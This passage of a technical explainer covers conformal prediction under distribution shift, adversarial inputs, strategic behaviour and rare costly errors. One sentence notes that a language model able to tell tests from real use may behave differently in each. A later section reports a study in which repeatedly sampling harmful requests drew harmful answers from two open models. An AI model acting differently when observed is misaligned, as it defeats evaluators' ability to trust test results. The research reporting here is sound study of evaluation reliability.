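With γ = 0.01 and α(1) = α = 0.1, the bound is 0.91/(0.01 × T), which is 9.1 percentage points for T = 1,000 and 0.91 points for T = 10,000. The fourth step also implies a tighter limit on how far the error rate can exceed α. This limit is (α(1) + γ)/(γT), or 1.1 points for T = 1,000. Coverage over the first 1,000 predictions is therefore between 88.9% and 99.1% for any sequence of data.

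A larger γ tightens the bound and speeds up adaptation, but makes set sizes less stable. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 to predict daily stock volatility with a 90% coverage target, and measured coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days. With a fixed α, coverage strayed far from 90% on four of the 12 stocks they examined, and the intervals failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. When they adjusted α, coverage varied no more than it would by chance if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss.

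### What the long-run guarantee leaves out

The adjustment needs prompt feedback. A forecaster learns today's temperature before making tomorrow's forecast, but a doctor who predicts five-year survival may wait years to learn whether a prediction was right, and by then the patient population may have changed again.

The guarantee also applies only to the average error rate over time, so it allows long runs of errors. Suppose the intervals contain the truth on 900 days in a row. With γ = 0.01, this raises the working value from 0.1 to 1, where the intervals are almost empty. If the weather then worsens, the forecaster can miss 112 days in a row before the working value falls below zero and the method has to return an interval that includes every temperature. The error rate over the whole period is about 11%, which is within the bound, but all the errors occurred during the bad weather.

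A method can even meet the bound without looking at the data. For example, it could return the empty set whenever the working value is above zero and the set of all possible answers otherwise. After a short initial period, it would repeat a cycle of one empty set and nine full sets, with an error rate of exactly 10%.

Gibbs and Candès addressed short-term coverage in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022). Their first paper had bounded the error at individual times only under restrictive assumptions, including that the size of the shift is known and the model is never refitted. The later method adapts to changes in the size of the shift and needs none of these assumptions. Its bounds are weaker when the distribution changes faster, and they require the scores and their estimated quantiles to be reasonably smooth.

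### Does the adjustment need conformal prediction?

Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström (2024) conclude in *Beyond Conformal Predictors* that "there is nothing conformal about ACI" (adaptive conformal inference). The proof of ACI's long-run guarantee uses only the update rule and what happens at the two extremes, so the method could return random sets between them and the guarantee would still hold. The guarantee comes from a feedback loop, like a thermostat that turns the heating up or down according to the last reading. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) changes how the sets are built but keeps the long-run guarantee, because its update also depends only on whether each set contained the truth.

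Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström themselves reply to part of this argument. They say that users should at least require *nested* sets, meaning that the set at a higher confidence level contains every answer in the set at a lower level. Otherwise, a diagnostic model might include "healthy" at 70% and 99% confidence but exclude it at 90%. Nesting rules out random sets, but many non-conformal methods also satisfy it, including the textbook intervals for linear regression.

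A second reply is that if the data turn out to be exchangeable, full conformal prediction with ties broken at random makes errors independently, with probability α at each step. This rules out the systematic clustering of errors that the long-run guarantee allows. Other methods lack this guarantee, though conformal prediction keeps it exactly only while α stays fixed.

Conformal scores may still produce smaller sets, and Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström tested this on handwritten digits and wine ratings. When they updated the model after every case, conformal and other methods performed almost equally well, but the conformal ones needed more computation. When they trained the model once, the methods without a calibration set usually did better because they could train on all the data. On the digits, the split conformal sets contained about 0.6 wrong labels on average, compared with about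 0.05 for the alternative. These results suggest that a user who wants only the long-run guarantee has little reason to set aside calibration data. However, they come from only two datasets, and the competing methods used different scores, so they do not establish that calibration generally wastes data.

### Detecting a loss of exchangeability

Conformal prediction can also help detect a shift. If the data are exchangeable and we compare each new case with all the earlier ones, breaking ties at random, the conformal p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A run of low p-values is therefore evidence against exchangeability.

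A user can measure this evidence as data arrive by tracking the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit and bets on each p-value. One possible bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 if the p-value is at most 0.5, and by 0.5 otherwise. Under exchangeability the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 1. A theorem by Jean Ville then implies that the probability of the gambler's money ever reaching 100 units is at most 1%. The user can therefore check the total after every case and raise an alarm at 100, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

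Suppose the forecaster's errors have long been spread evenly between 0 and 4 degrees, and then they double. Three quarters of new errors now exceed the old median of 2 degrees, so three quarters of the p-values are below 0.5. The gambler's money grows by about 14% a day and reaches 100 after roughly 35 days. Over those days, the forecaster's intervals have only half their intended coverage.

Detection takes longer if the shift follows a quiet period, because a gambler who bets on low p-values tends to lose money while the data are exchangeable. After 100 quiet days, the gambler in the example would typically need about 110 more days just to recover the losses. Methods for detecting a change therefore restart the betting from time to time, although this can cause occasional false alarms.

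Vladimir Vovk, Ilia Nouretdinov and Alexander Gammerman introduced online tests of exchangeability in 2003. Using such tests, researchers have since found that the US postal digits, a standard benchmark since the 1990s, are not exchangeable in their original order, and that red and white wines are not exchangeable in a widely used dataset of wine ratings. Vovk and colleagues also detected drift in the electricity data. However, the absence of an alarm does not establish exchangeability, because the test may be looking for the wrong pattern. An alarm also doesn't identify the kind of shift, so the user still has to choose a correction.

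### Coverage of each class after a shift

A shift can also reduce coverage for some labels and raise it for others, leaving the average unchanged. Han and Qu (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Class Conditional Coverage under Distribution Shift*, found this in a standard benchmark for recognising 60 human actions from joint movements. The benchmark uses different people for training and testing. Split conformal prediction with a 90% target had close to 90% coverage overall, but only about 70% for the worst action and below 80% for ten actions.

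Under pure label shift, calibrating separately for each true label preserves the coverage guarantee, because cases with the same label are still exchangeable. Han and Qu prove that if the inputs and their relation to the labels both change, no method can guarantee coverage for each class with prediction sets close to the smallest possible, unless it has some labelled cases from the new population.

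Suppose a clinic adopts a model from elsewhere and has its own patients' records but not their diagnoses. The ill patients might be the ones to whom the model gives a high probability of disease, or they might include many to whom it gives a low one. The records are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only the records must produce the same prediction sets. Sets designed for the first case will omit "disease" for too many ill patients in the second, while sets that allow for the second will include "disease" too often in the first.

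Labelled cases from the new population solve this, and Han and Qu work out how many are necessary. Coverage alone needs only nine per class at a 90% target, or 19 at 95%, which are the usual minimums for a finite threshold. Keeping the sets small needs more. Suppose that no label should enter the prediction sets more than a fraction ε more often than it would with the ideal threshold for its class. With K classes, the necessary number of cases per class is then proportional to

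log K/ε².

Halving ε therefore takes four times as many labels, while going from 60 classes to 1,000 takes only about 1.7 times as many per class. The formula leaves out a constant that depends on the scores. If the two density constants in Han and Qu's upper bound are equal, 60 classes need about 390 labelled cases each to reach ε = 0.1 with 95% confidence. The matching lower bound applies to the hardest shifts. In Han and Qu's experiments, only about 25 labelled cases per class brought coverage close to that achieved with a much larger labelled sample.

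Unlabelled cases are a poor substitute for labelled ones. Han and Qu considered using the classifier's own guesses as extra labels. Even with unlimited unlabelled data and ideal tuning, this made the real labels at most 8% more effective for the classes that had lost the most coverage, because the classifier's guesses were least reliable for those classes.

Calibrating each class on data from the original people, with no new labels, recovered a substantial part of the lost coverage on the 60 actions. It failed under a more severe shift, with test data from a different motion sensor and only five actions. Overall coverage with a single threshold fell to about half the target, most prediction sets were empty, and for one action the sets never contained the true answer. Reweighting restored overall coverage only by making the sets much larger, and coverage for the worst action stayed below the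 target. A user could have noticed the empty sets without new labels, but finding out which actions had lost coverage required labelled recordings from the new sensor.

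## What if inputs are chosen in response to the predictor?

A new sensor or a change in the weather alters the data for reasons unrelated to the predictor. In other settings, the new inputs or outcomes depend on the predictor itself. This can make old calibration cases misleading in four ways:

- An attacker can make small changes to an input so that the prediction set misses the true answer. The calibration scores come from unaltered inputs, while the attacker searches for changes that raise the true answer's score.
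- People can alter their own features to get a better result. The calibration cases may come from people who did not yet know what the model rewards.
- Acting on a prediction can change the outcome. A lender who charges risky borrowers more may cause some of them to default, and outcomes recorded before the lender used the model would not show this.
- An algorithm can use its earlier results to decide which input to try next. The new input then depends on the calibration cases, so someone looking through the shuffled slips in the bag could often guess which one came last.

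### Small malicious changes

Neural networks can misclassify an image after an attacker makes changes too small for a person to notice. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that keeps its coverage under such attacks if the altered input lies within a fixed distance ε of the original. For images, the distance is usually the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

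*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple repair that preserves coverage. The user calibrates as usual on unaltered cases. For each possible answer to a new case, the user then finds the lowest score that answer has at any input within distance ε of the observed one, and includes the answer in the prediction set if that score is no higher than the threshold.

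1. The altered input is within ε of the original, so the original is within ε of the altered input. The search therefore includes the original.
2. The lowest score for the true answer is thus no higher than its score at the original input.
3. The original case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, so its score is within the threshold with probability at least 1 − α.
4. Whenever that happens, the lowest score is also within the threshold, and the set contains the true answer.

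The first step needs care when the attacker can make changes in only one direction. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) explains that the user has to reason about the original input without seeing it. For example, if an attacker can delete up to two words from a message, the user must search over all ways of adding up to two words.

Suppose the forecaster's model raises its forecast by 2 degrees for each unit increase in a pressure reading, and an attacker can alter the reading by up to 0.5 units. The attacker can then move the forecast by at most 1 degree, so if the forecaster sees a forecast of 18, the unaltered forecast was between 17 and 19. With a threshold of 3.0 degrees, the interval must run from 14 to 22 instead of 15 to 21.

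Jeary and colleagues also describe a version that does the extra computation during calibration. It replaces each calibration score with the highest score the true answer gets for any input within ε of that case's input, and uses ordinary scores for new cases. These highest scores are exchangeable with the new case's highest score, which the attacker cannot exceed. In the forecaster's example, every calibration error rises by 1 degree, so the interval is again 14 to 22. This version is faster for new cases, but the user must recalibrate to change ε.

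### Bounding the score of a neural network

The forecaster can work out the lowest score by hand, but with a neural network there are too many nearby inputs to check one by one. Jeary and colleagues use verification software, which calculates limits on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. The table gives their results for three image benchmarks with a 90% coverage target. An attacker had altered all the test images.

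| Benchmark | Ordinary coverage | Ordinary set size | Protected coverage | Protected set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | 87.8% | 1.7 | 98.6% | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | 89.0% | 6.7 | 97.1% | 22.5 |
| TinyImageNet (200 labels) | 88.6% | 38.2 | 95.8% | 72.5 |

The attacks lowered coverage by only one or two percentage points, while the protection made the sets two to three times as large. The protected sets have to allow for the worst possible change to every image, including changes the tested attack did not find. The need for protection was clearer in a simulated game where the model predicted the players' total reward. Without protection, the strongest attack reduced coverage to 74.5%. Protection raised it to at least 96.6% but made the intervals 64% to 74% longer.

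Verification is also slow, taking about 7 seconds per image for the CIFAR-100 network. Jeary and colleagues acknowledge that for large networks, exact verification is infeasible and approximate limits are too loose to be useful.

Another option is to build a network whose outputs cannot change faster than a known rate, like the forecaster's 2 degrees per unit. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses such networks to enlarge the sets and to bound how far ordinary coverage could fall under attack. This bound holds for all values of ε at once. A user who needs small sets can therefore leave them unchanged and report the lower guaranteed coverage.

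### Protection by adding noise

Gendler and colleagues used *randomised smoothing*, which works with any model. The user adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their scores. Two nearby inputs produce similar noisy copies, so their average scores must also be similar.

Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. If S is the average score, a number between 0 and 1, then an attack can change Φ⁻¹(S) by at most ε/σ. The user therefore adds ε/σ to Φ⁻¹ of the threshold. With ε = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, a threshold of 0.85 becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.85) + 0.5), or about 0.94. If the score is one minus a label's probability, a label then needs an average probability of about 6% to enter the set, instead of 15%.

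However, this calculation requires the exact average over all possible noise, which users can only estimate from a finite number of copies. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) showed in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* that the original guarantee fails in practice because it ignores the estimation error. Bounding the error separately for every calibration case doesn't work well. With 10,000 cases and 99.9% confidence in each bound, the probability that all the bounds hold could be as low as 0.005%.

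Yan and colleagues instead use the estimated average as the score. This keeps the calibration and new scores exchangeable, and they allow for estimation error only in the new case. With 256 noisy copies, the margin for this error is about 0.12 at each of two steps. In the example above, the two margins push the threshold past 1, so every label enters the set. In their experiments, the corrected method also returned all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet.

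They then changed the score so that fewer cases scored just above the threshold, and raising the threshold therefore added fewer labels. With further improvements to the training and the error bound, the average set sizes fell to 2.3, 18 and 59. The new score relies on an extra sample of labelled cases, and Jeary and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on which cases were in it. On their own CIFAR-10 network, the sets averaged 8.4 of the 10 labels. They had not trained that network on noisy images, which may explain part of the difference.

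*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) obtained smaller sets by using the whole distribution of the noisy scores instead of only their average, but it still needed about 10,000 noisy copies per input. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* later achieved similar set sizes with about 200.

The same three researchers then reduced the number to one. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, add noise once to each calibration input and once to the new input. The noisy cases are still exchangeable, so ordinary calibration gives coverage of at least 1 − α without an attack. An attack can then reduce coverage to no less than

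Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − ε/σ).

With ε/σ = 0.5, an attack could reduce coverage from 90% to 78%, so the user calibrates for 96.3% to guarantee 90%. The sets are about as large as those of the 2025 method with 64 to 128 copies. For 5,000 ImageNet images and a large model, the single-copy method took under three minutes, while the method with 128 copies took almost six hours.

This guarantee holds only on average over the noise. The same image can get quite different prediction sets on different runs, and an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break the coverage. The noise must therefore be fresh and secret for each new input.

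A weaker goal is to cover most small changes instead of all. *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) assumes that the changes come from a known random distribution, which allows smaller sets. This assumption suits accidental disturbances such as camera noise, but an attacker does not choose changes at random.

### Tampered calibration data

An attacker who can change the calibration data can make every later prediction set too small without altering new inputs. The attacker lowers the scores of some calibration cases, which lowers the threshold.

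If the attacker altered at most m cases, the user can compensate by setting the threshold at the (k + m)-th smallest score in the altered list instead of the k-th. Fewer than k of the original scores were below the original threshold, and altering m scores can put at most m more below it, so the new threshold is at least as high as the original. If one of the forecaster's nine errors might be false, the threshold becomes the ninth smallest error, 4.2 degrees, instead of the eighth. If two might be false, the interval must include every temperature. With 1,000 cases and α = 0.1, k is 901, so the threshold stays finite for up to 99 altered cases.

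Zargarbashi and colleagues (2024) find a lower threshold that is still safe by also assuming a limit on how far the attacker can move each input. They search for the highest threshold that the original data could have produced, given the altered data and these limits. They do the same for false labels, and the user can combine this protection with protection against altered new inputs.

Tampering with the training data is a different problem, because a worse model enlarges the sets but does not lower their coverage. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes a defence by Scholten and Günnemann that combines models trained on separate parts of the data, which limits the effect of a few false cases.

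### People who respond to the model

Suppose a lender uses a model to predict whether loan applicants will repay or default, and rejects anyone whose prediction set includes "default". Some applicants might try to keep "default" out of their sets by borrowing from relatives to pay off a credit card just before applying, which improves their record without making them more likely to repay.

Suppose the score is one minus a label's predicted probability and the threshold is 0.80, so the prediction set includes "default" if its probability is at least 0.20. For an applicant who will default, the model gives "default" a probability of 0.30 before the applicant pays off the card and 0.10 afterwards. The payment therefore removes the true label from the set.

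*Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) adapts calibration to this problem. The user lists the ways in which people might alter their features, including making no change. Each calibration case then gets the highest score that its true answer would have under any listed alteration, and the user computes the threshold from these scores as usual. For a past applicant like the one above, the lender would use a score of 0.90 instead of 0.70.

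The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, the new case's set contains the true answer under every listed alteration. The cases' highest scores across those alterations are exchangeable, so the new case's highest score is within the threshold with at least that probability, and its other scores are then within it too. Calibration against small malicious changes uses the same argument, but limits the changes by distance rather than by a list of plausible actions.

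If the lender's threshold rises to 0.92, the prediction set includes "default" for any applicant whose probability of default is at least 0.08. The lender then also rejects honest applicants with a 0.10 probability of default, whom it would previously have accepted.

The theorem assumes that the true answer stays the same when people change their features. Paying off a card with borrowed money may fit this, but finding a steadier job does not, because it makes default less likely as well as improving the record. Csillag and colleagues call the assumption restrictive but typical of research on strategic behaviour.

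They tested the method on nine datasets with simulated responses. In one simulation, people chose the alteration with the greatest benefit after subtracting its cost. In the other, they tried small random changes step by step and kept the best. The table gives results for four of the datasets with a 90% target. The ranges cover both kinds of response and two models, one of them retrained on altered features.

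| Prediction | Coverage, ordinary method | Coverage, strategic method | Labels added per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default in Taiwan | 74–78% | 90–91% | 0.32–0.46 |
| Students dropping out | 49–76% | 90–92% | 0.52–1.40 |
| Spam email | 15–46% | 87–91% | 0.38–1.06 |
| Online sales | 44–72% | 88–89% | 0.08–0.14 |

The ordinary method lost much more coverage here than it did against the small image changes. For credit default, which has only two labels, the strategic method restored coverage by adding the second label to roughly a third or more of the sets. The tests used the same simulated responses as the calibration, so they show that calibration works when the lender's list of responses is right, but not how real applicants behave.

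Csillag and colleagues also tested cases where people made more effort than the user expected. Coverage generally fell below the target, unless calibration had already allowed for so many steps that further effort made little difference.

### Responses that depend on the threshold

In the loan example, the new threshold also produces a different response from the one the lender calibrated against. With a threshold of 0.80, applicants only need to bring their probability of default below 0.20, but with a threshold of 0.92 they need to bring it below 0.08, so they may alter their records more.

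The theorem avoids this circularity by requiring a list of alterations that doesn't depend on the threshold. The lender can make such a list by including the responses to every possible threshold. Coverage then holds for whichever threshold the calibration produces, but the sets may be larger than necessary.

Such a list is not enough when the prediction changes the outcome. Csillag and colleagues leave this case to future work. Suppose a lender predicts what each borrower will owe in a year and charges more interest when the interval is wider. The extra interest makes debts harder to predict. Suppose also that, when the interval is plus or minus t thousand pounds, the absolute errors are spread evenly between 0 and 5 + 0.4t thousand pounds.

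The lender first calibrates on borrowers who paid no extra interest. With plenty of data, the 90% interval is ±4.5. Once the lender charges interest based on this interval, errors reach 6.8, and coverage is only 66%. Recalibrating on these borrowers gives ±6.1, but the wider interval raises interest again, so coverage is 82%. After another round, coverage is 87%. The interval settles at about ±7.0, where it has 90% coverage among the borrowers it affects.

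Recalibration does not always converge. If errors reached 5 + 1.2t instead, each round would multiply the previous width by 1.08 and add 4.5, so the intervals would grow without limit. Even when recalibration converges, each round takes a year in this example, and coverage is too low until it does.

If answers arrive quickly, the user can adjust α online instead, because that long-run guarantee holds for any sequence of data. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) extends this guarantee to the multivalid coverage described earlier.

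### Algorithms that choose their own data

A protein design laboratory may let an algorithm choose which protein to make next. The algorithm fits a model to earlier measurements and favours proteins the model predicts will work well. The inputs therefore change in a way that depends on the earlier data, while the relation between input and answer stays the same. This kind of change is called *feedback covariate shift*.

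Ordinary density-ratio weights are not valid here because, if one of the calibration proteins had been the new one, the algorithm would have learned from different measurements and might have made a different choice.

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues give a general solution in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*. Put all n + 1 cases in a bag and let f be the joint probability density of seeing them in a particular order. The weight of case i is

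p_i = (sum of f over the orders in which case i is last)/(sum of f over all orders).

The weight on case i is the probability that case i is the new one, given the contents of the bag. Setting the threshold with these weights therefore gives coverage of at least 1 − α for any f. The weights are equal when the data are exchangeable.

The weights are simpler for a single round of protein design. Suppose the laboratory drew the earlier proteins independently from a known distribution q. The weight of protein i is then proportional to the probability that the algorithm would have chosen it after learning from all the others, divided by its probability under q. The unknown relation between proteins and measurements cancels, as it does under ordinary covariate shift. But the user has to recalculate the weights for each candidate answer, because the algorithm's choice could have depended on that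 answer.

Suppose the laboratory drew nine proteins at random from a library of 100, so q is 0.01 for each. If the algorithm chose the new protein with probability 0.10, its weight before rescaling is 10. If the nine earlier proteins have a combined weight of 2, they make up 17% of the total, and the interval at α = 0.2 is infinite. If the algorithm had spread its choices more evenly, the new protein might have a weight of 2 and the others a combined weight of 9. The earlier proteins would then make up 82% of the total, which is enough for a finite interval.

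An algorithm that always picks the protein with the highest prediction usually gives infinite intervals, because it would have had no chance of choosing most of the earlier proteins. Prinster and colleagues therefore limit how strongly the algorithm can favour particular inputs. In an experiment on health-spending data, their algorithm explored slowly until it had collected enough data.

Repeated choices make the calculation much harder, since even ten cases have 3,628,800 possible orders. Practical versions of the method use approximate weights that account for only a few steps of feedback. In ten-round experiments on designing blue fluorescent proteins, these versions maintained coverage in the later rounds.

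Valid weights exist for any distribution, but calculating them requires knowing f, apart from factors that are the same in every order. Someone who knew f completely could work out the distribution of the new answer directly and would not need conformal prediction. The method is useful when the unknown parts of f cancel, as they do when a laboratory knows its own algorithm's selection probabilities. A lender can't rely on this because it has no such formula for how applicants will behave.

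### What each guarantee assumes

The table compares what happens when an assumption is wrong.

| Setting | Assumption | If the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | No change is larger than ε | With single-copy smoothing set for 90% coverage at ε/σ = 0.5, a change twice as large can reduce coverage to 78% |
| Tampered calibration data | At most m cases are false | Each additional false case costs at most 1/(n + 1) of coverage |
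| Strategic people | They use a listed alteration, and the true answer does not change | Coverage can fall by the average total-variation distance between the actual alteration and the closest listed one. If answers change, there is no bound |
| Changed outcomes | The response has settled before the final recalibration | Coverage can be far from the target, as in the first year of the debt example |
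| Self-chosen data | The selection probabilities are known, and the relation between input and answer is fixed | Wrong probabilities reduce coverage by at most the average share of weight given to the wrong cases |

The bound for strategic people guarantees nothing if the user lists only exact alterations and people do something slightly different, because the total-variation distance is then 1. Csillag and colleagues therefore recommend including some randomness in the listed alterations, so that they overlap with what people actually do.

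The assumptions also differ in how far the user can enforce them. A laboratory can record its algorithm's selection probabilities, and an organisation can restrict access to its calibration data. But an attacker who controls an image has no reason to keep the change below ε, unless a larger change would be noticeable or would alter the true label. Borrowers can find new ways to improve their records after the lender calibrates, and a language model that can distinguish tests from real use may behave differently in each. In these cases, the user can only estimate the response from past behaviour, and behaviour may change again once the new threshold takes effect.

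## Can conformal methods guard against rare, costly errors?

Coverage is a share of cases, so every miss lowers it by the same amount, however much harm the miss does. Suppose ten of 10,000 patients have a dangerous disease. If a clinic's prediction sets never include that disease, coverage falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. A 95% target permits 500 misses, and all ten patients with the disease can be among them. If missing the disease does 1,000 times as much harm as missing a cold, these ten misses do as much harm as missing a cold in all 10,000 patients.

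Ordinary scores make this outcome fairly likely, because classifiers tend to give a rare disease a low probability even for many patients who have it. If the threshold admits labels with a probability of at least 0.15, a patient with a 5% chance of the disease gets a prediction set that omits the disease, though most doctors would test for a deadly, treatable disease at 5%. The calibration data contain no information about harm, so the threshold cannot reflect it.

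### The data needed for small error rates

One response is to demand a much smaller error rate, α. A finite threshold requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases, so an error rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999. Label-conditional calibration has the same minimum for each label. If a condition occurs in one case in 10,000, 99% coverage for that condition requires at least 99 cases with it, and finding them takes about a million labelled cases.

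Even with 999,999 calibration cases, the guarantee of a one-in-a-million error rate holds only on average over calibration sets. The true error rate exceeds one in a million for 37% of calibration sets and two in a million for 14%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out that this kind of variation is especially harmful in safety-critical applications, where users depend on a single model.

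A user who wants 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most p needs about three times as many calibration cases. When the threshold is the largest calibration score, the true error rate exceeds p only if all n calibration scores fall in the lowest 1 − p fraction of the score distribution. The probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n.

The same formula applies to ordinary safety testing. If a system fails with probability p, its chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, or 1% for 300 trials. Conformal calibration sets a threshold instead of testing a finished system, but it needs just as much data to rule out rare failures.

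Engineers met this limit long before conformal prediction became popular. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that statistical testing could not establish the reliability of life-critical software. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, of testing without a failure. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) discusses the same problem for driverless cars. Showing that a car has fewer than one fatal accident per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without one. The paper instead proposes a conservative form of Bayesian inference, which combines the test results with prior beliefs about the failure rate.

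### Repeated use

A system with a low error rate still makes many errors if people use it often enough. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of at least one error reaches 50% after 69 independent uses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that receives a million queries a day and answers each one harmfully with probability one in a million. Such a model produces one harmful answer a day on average and, if the answers are independent, at least one on 63% of days.

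They also tested the effect of repeating a request by putting 313 harmful requests to five models and scoring the answers with an automated judge. When each model answered once, choosing the most probable next word at every step, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B had answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once, and Qwen2.5-7B 63.9%. Testing only one answer per request had therefore underestimated the risk and missed the difference between the two models.

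A user who wants to avoid any miss over N uses can limit the error rate of each use to ε/N. The chance of at least one miss is then at most ε, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities (the *union bound*). For 1,000 uses and ε = 5%, each use needs an error rate of at most 0.005%, which requires at least 19,999 calibration cases, compared with 19 for a single use at 5%.

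The union bound is nearly tight here, though it is often loose. If the threshold is the largest of n calibration scores, all N new scores stay within it with probability n/(n + N), because each of the n + N scores is equally likely to be the largest. For 1,000 uses, this probability reaches 95% at n = 19,000, so the union bound requires only about 5% more data than necessary.

The prediction sets also grow. If errors follow a bell curve, covering 1,000 uses instead of one roughly doubles the interval, from ±1.96 to ±4.06 standard deviations. If they follow the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values more often, the interval becomes about 1,000 times as long.

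The chance of a bad threshold can accumulate in a similar way when a user recalibrates repeatedly. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that ordinary guarantees apply to a single calibration set whose size is fixed in advance. A user who recalibrates every week may have a 90% chance of a good threshold each time, but a much lower chance that every threshold over a year is good.

### Replacing misses with losses

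Another response is to include the harm in the calibration. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, replace the miss with a *loss*, a number that says how bad an outcome is. The user chooses a setting λ, where a higher λ means more caution, such as a larger prediction set. The loss of calibration case i at that setting is L_i(λ). It must never exceed a known maximum B, and it must never increase when λ increases. If α now stands for the permitted average loss, the rule is to choose the smallest λ for which

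(L_1(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new case is then at most α if the cases are exchangeable. The proof compares the user's choice with the one they would make if they also knew the new case's losses.

1. This better-informed person chooses the smallest setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α.
2. That choice does not depend on the order of the cases, and the new case is equally likely to be any of them. Its expected loss at that setting is therefore at most α.
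3. The user does not know the new loss and counts it as B, the worst possible value. The user's setting is therefore at least as cautious.
4. More caution never increases the loss, so the new case's expected loss at the user's setting is also at most α.

If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule gives the ordinary conformal threshold. Other losses can distinguish between kinds of error. For example, Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to mark polyps in images of the gut. The loss was the fraction of the polyp left unmarked. They calibrated on 1,000 images with a target average loss of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss on the test images was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

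Even if every calibration case has zero loss, the left-hand side of the rule is B/(n + 1), so no setting can satisfy the rule for a target below that. To guarantee an average loss of at most £100 when the worst outcome costs £10 million, a user needs at least 99,999 calibration cases. With fewer, the method falls back on the most cautious setting, which the theorem assumes keeps every loss within the target.

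Suppose the clinic assigns a loss of 1,000 to missing the dangerous disease and 1 to any other miss. Leaving the disease out of every set then gives an average loss of at least 1, so a target of 0.1 prevents this and means that at most a tenth of ill patients can have sets that omit the disease. But the minimum sample size is 9,999 labelled patients, of whom about ten will be ill. Label-conditional calibration at 90% needs nine ill patients, or about 9,000 labelled ones. Weighting misses by severity limits how often the dangerous disease is missed, but it hardly changes the amount of data needed.

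The rule also fails if more caution can increase the loss, as when the clinic counts the harm of unnecessary tests, which increases as the sets grow. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then be arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. A user can repair this by replacing each loss with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one, but the result is useful only if the original loss rarely rises with caution. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof requires only a form of stability, meaning roughly that adding one case does not change the chosen setting in a way that matters for the loss. Losses that never rise with caution guarantee this stability, but other combinations of loss and algorithm can have it too.

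### Testing settings one by one

The same group had already developed a method for losses that can rise and fall, *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021). It treats each possible setting as a hypothesis to test. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the chosen setting has an expected loss of at most α.

1. List the settings in advance.
2. For each setting, use the calibration losses to compute a p-value for the hypothesis that its expected loss is above α. A low p-value is evidence that the setting is safe.
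3. Correct for the number of tests, and use any setting that passes.

The simplest correction applies the union bound. With N settings, a setting passes if its p-value is at most δ/N. If the loss is yes-or-no and a setting makes no errors in n cases, its p-value is (1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 1% and δ = 5%, a setting tested alone needs 299 cases without an error to pass, while each of 100 settings needs 757.

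The user can often avoid needing these extra cases by testing the settings in a fixed order, from most to least cautious, and stopping at the first failure. The procedure can approve an unsafe setting only if it approves the first unsafe one, which happens with probability at most δ. Every test can therefore use the full δ, and 299 cases without an error are again enough. However, the user has to choose the order without looking at the calibration data.

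Learn then Test can handle several losses at once, such as missed diseases and unnecessary tests, and can tune more than one parameter. It assumes that the calibration cases are independent draws from one distribution, not just exchangeable. If no setting passes the method's statistical tests, it returns none.

### When the average hides disasters

A low expected loss can still include disasters. The table compares three procedures with the same average loss.

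| Outcome | Average loss | Loss exceeded in at most 1% of cases | Average of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 1 every time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loses 1,000 in one case in 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Loses 100,000 in one case in 100,000 | 1 | 0 | 100 |

The third column is a high quantile of the loss, which financiers call *value at risk*. It does not measure how large the losses beyond that quantile are, so in this example the two procedures that can end in disaster score better on it. The last column, *conditional value at risk*, includes those losses, but it is still an average and does not distinguish a loss of 1,000 from a much rarer loss of 100,000.

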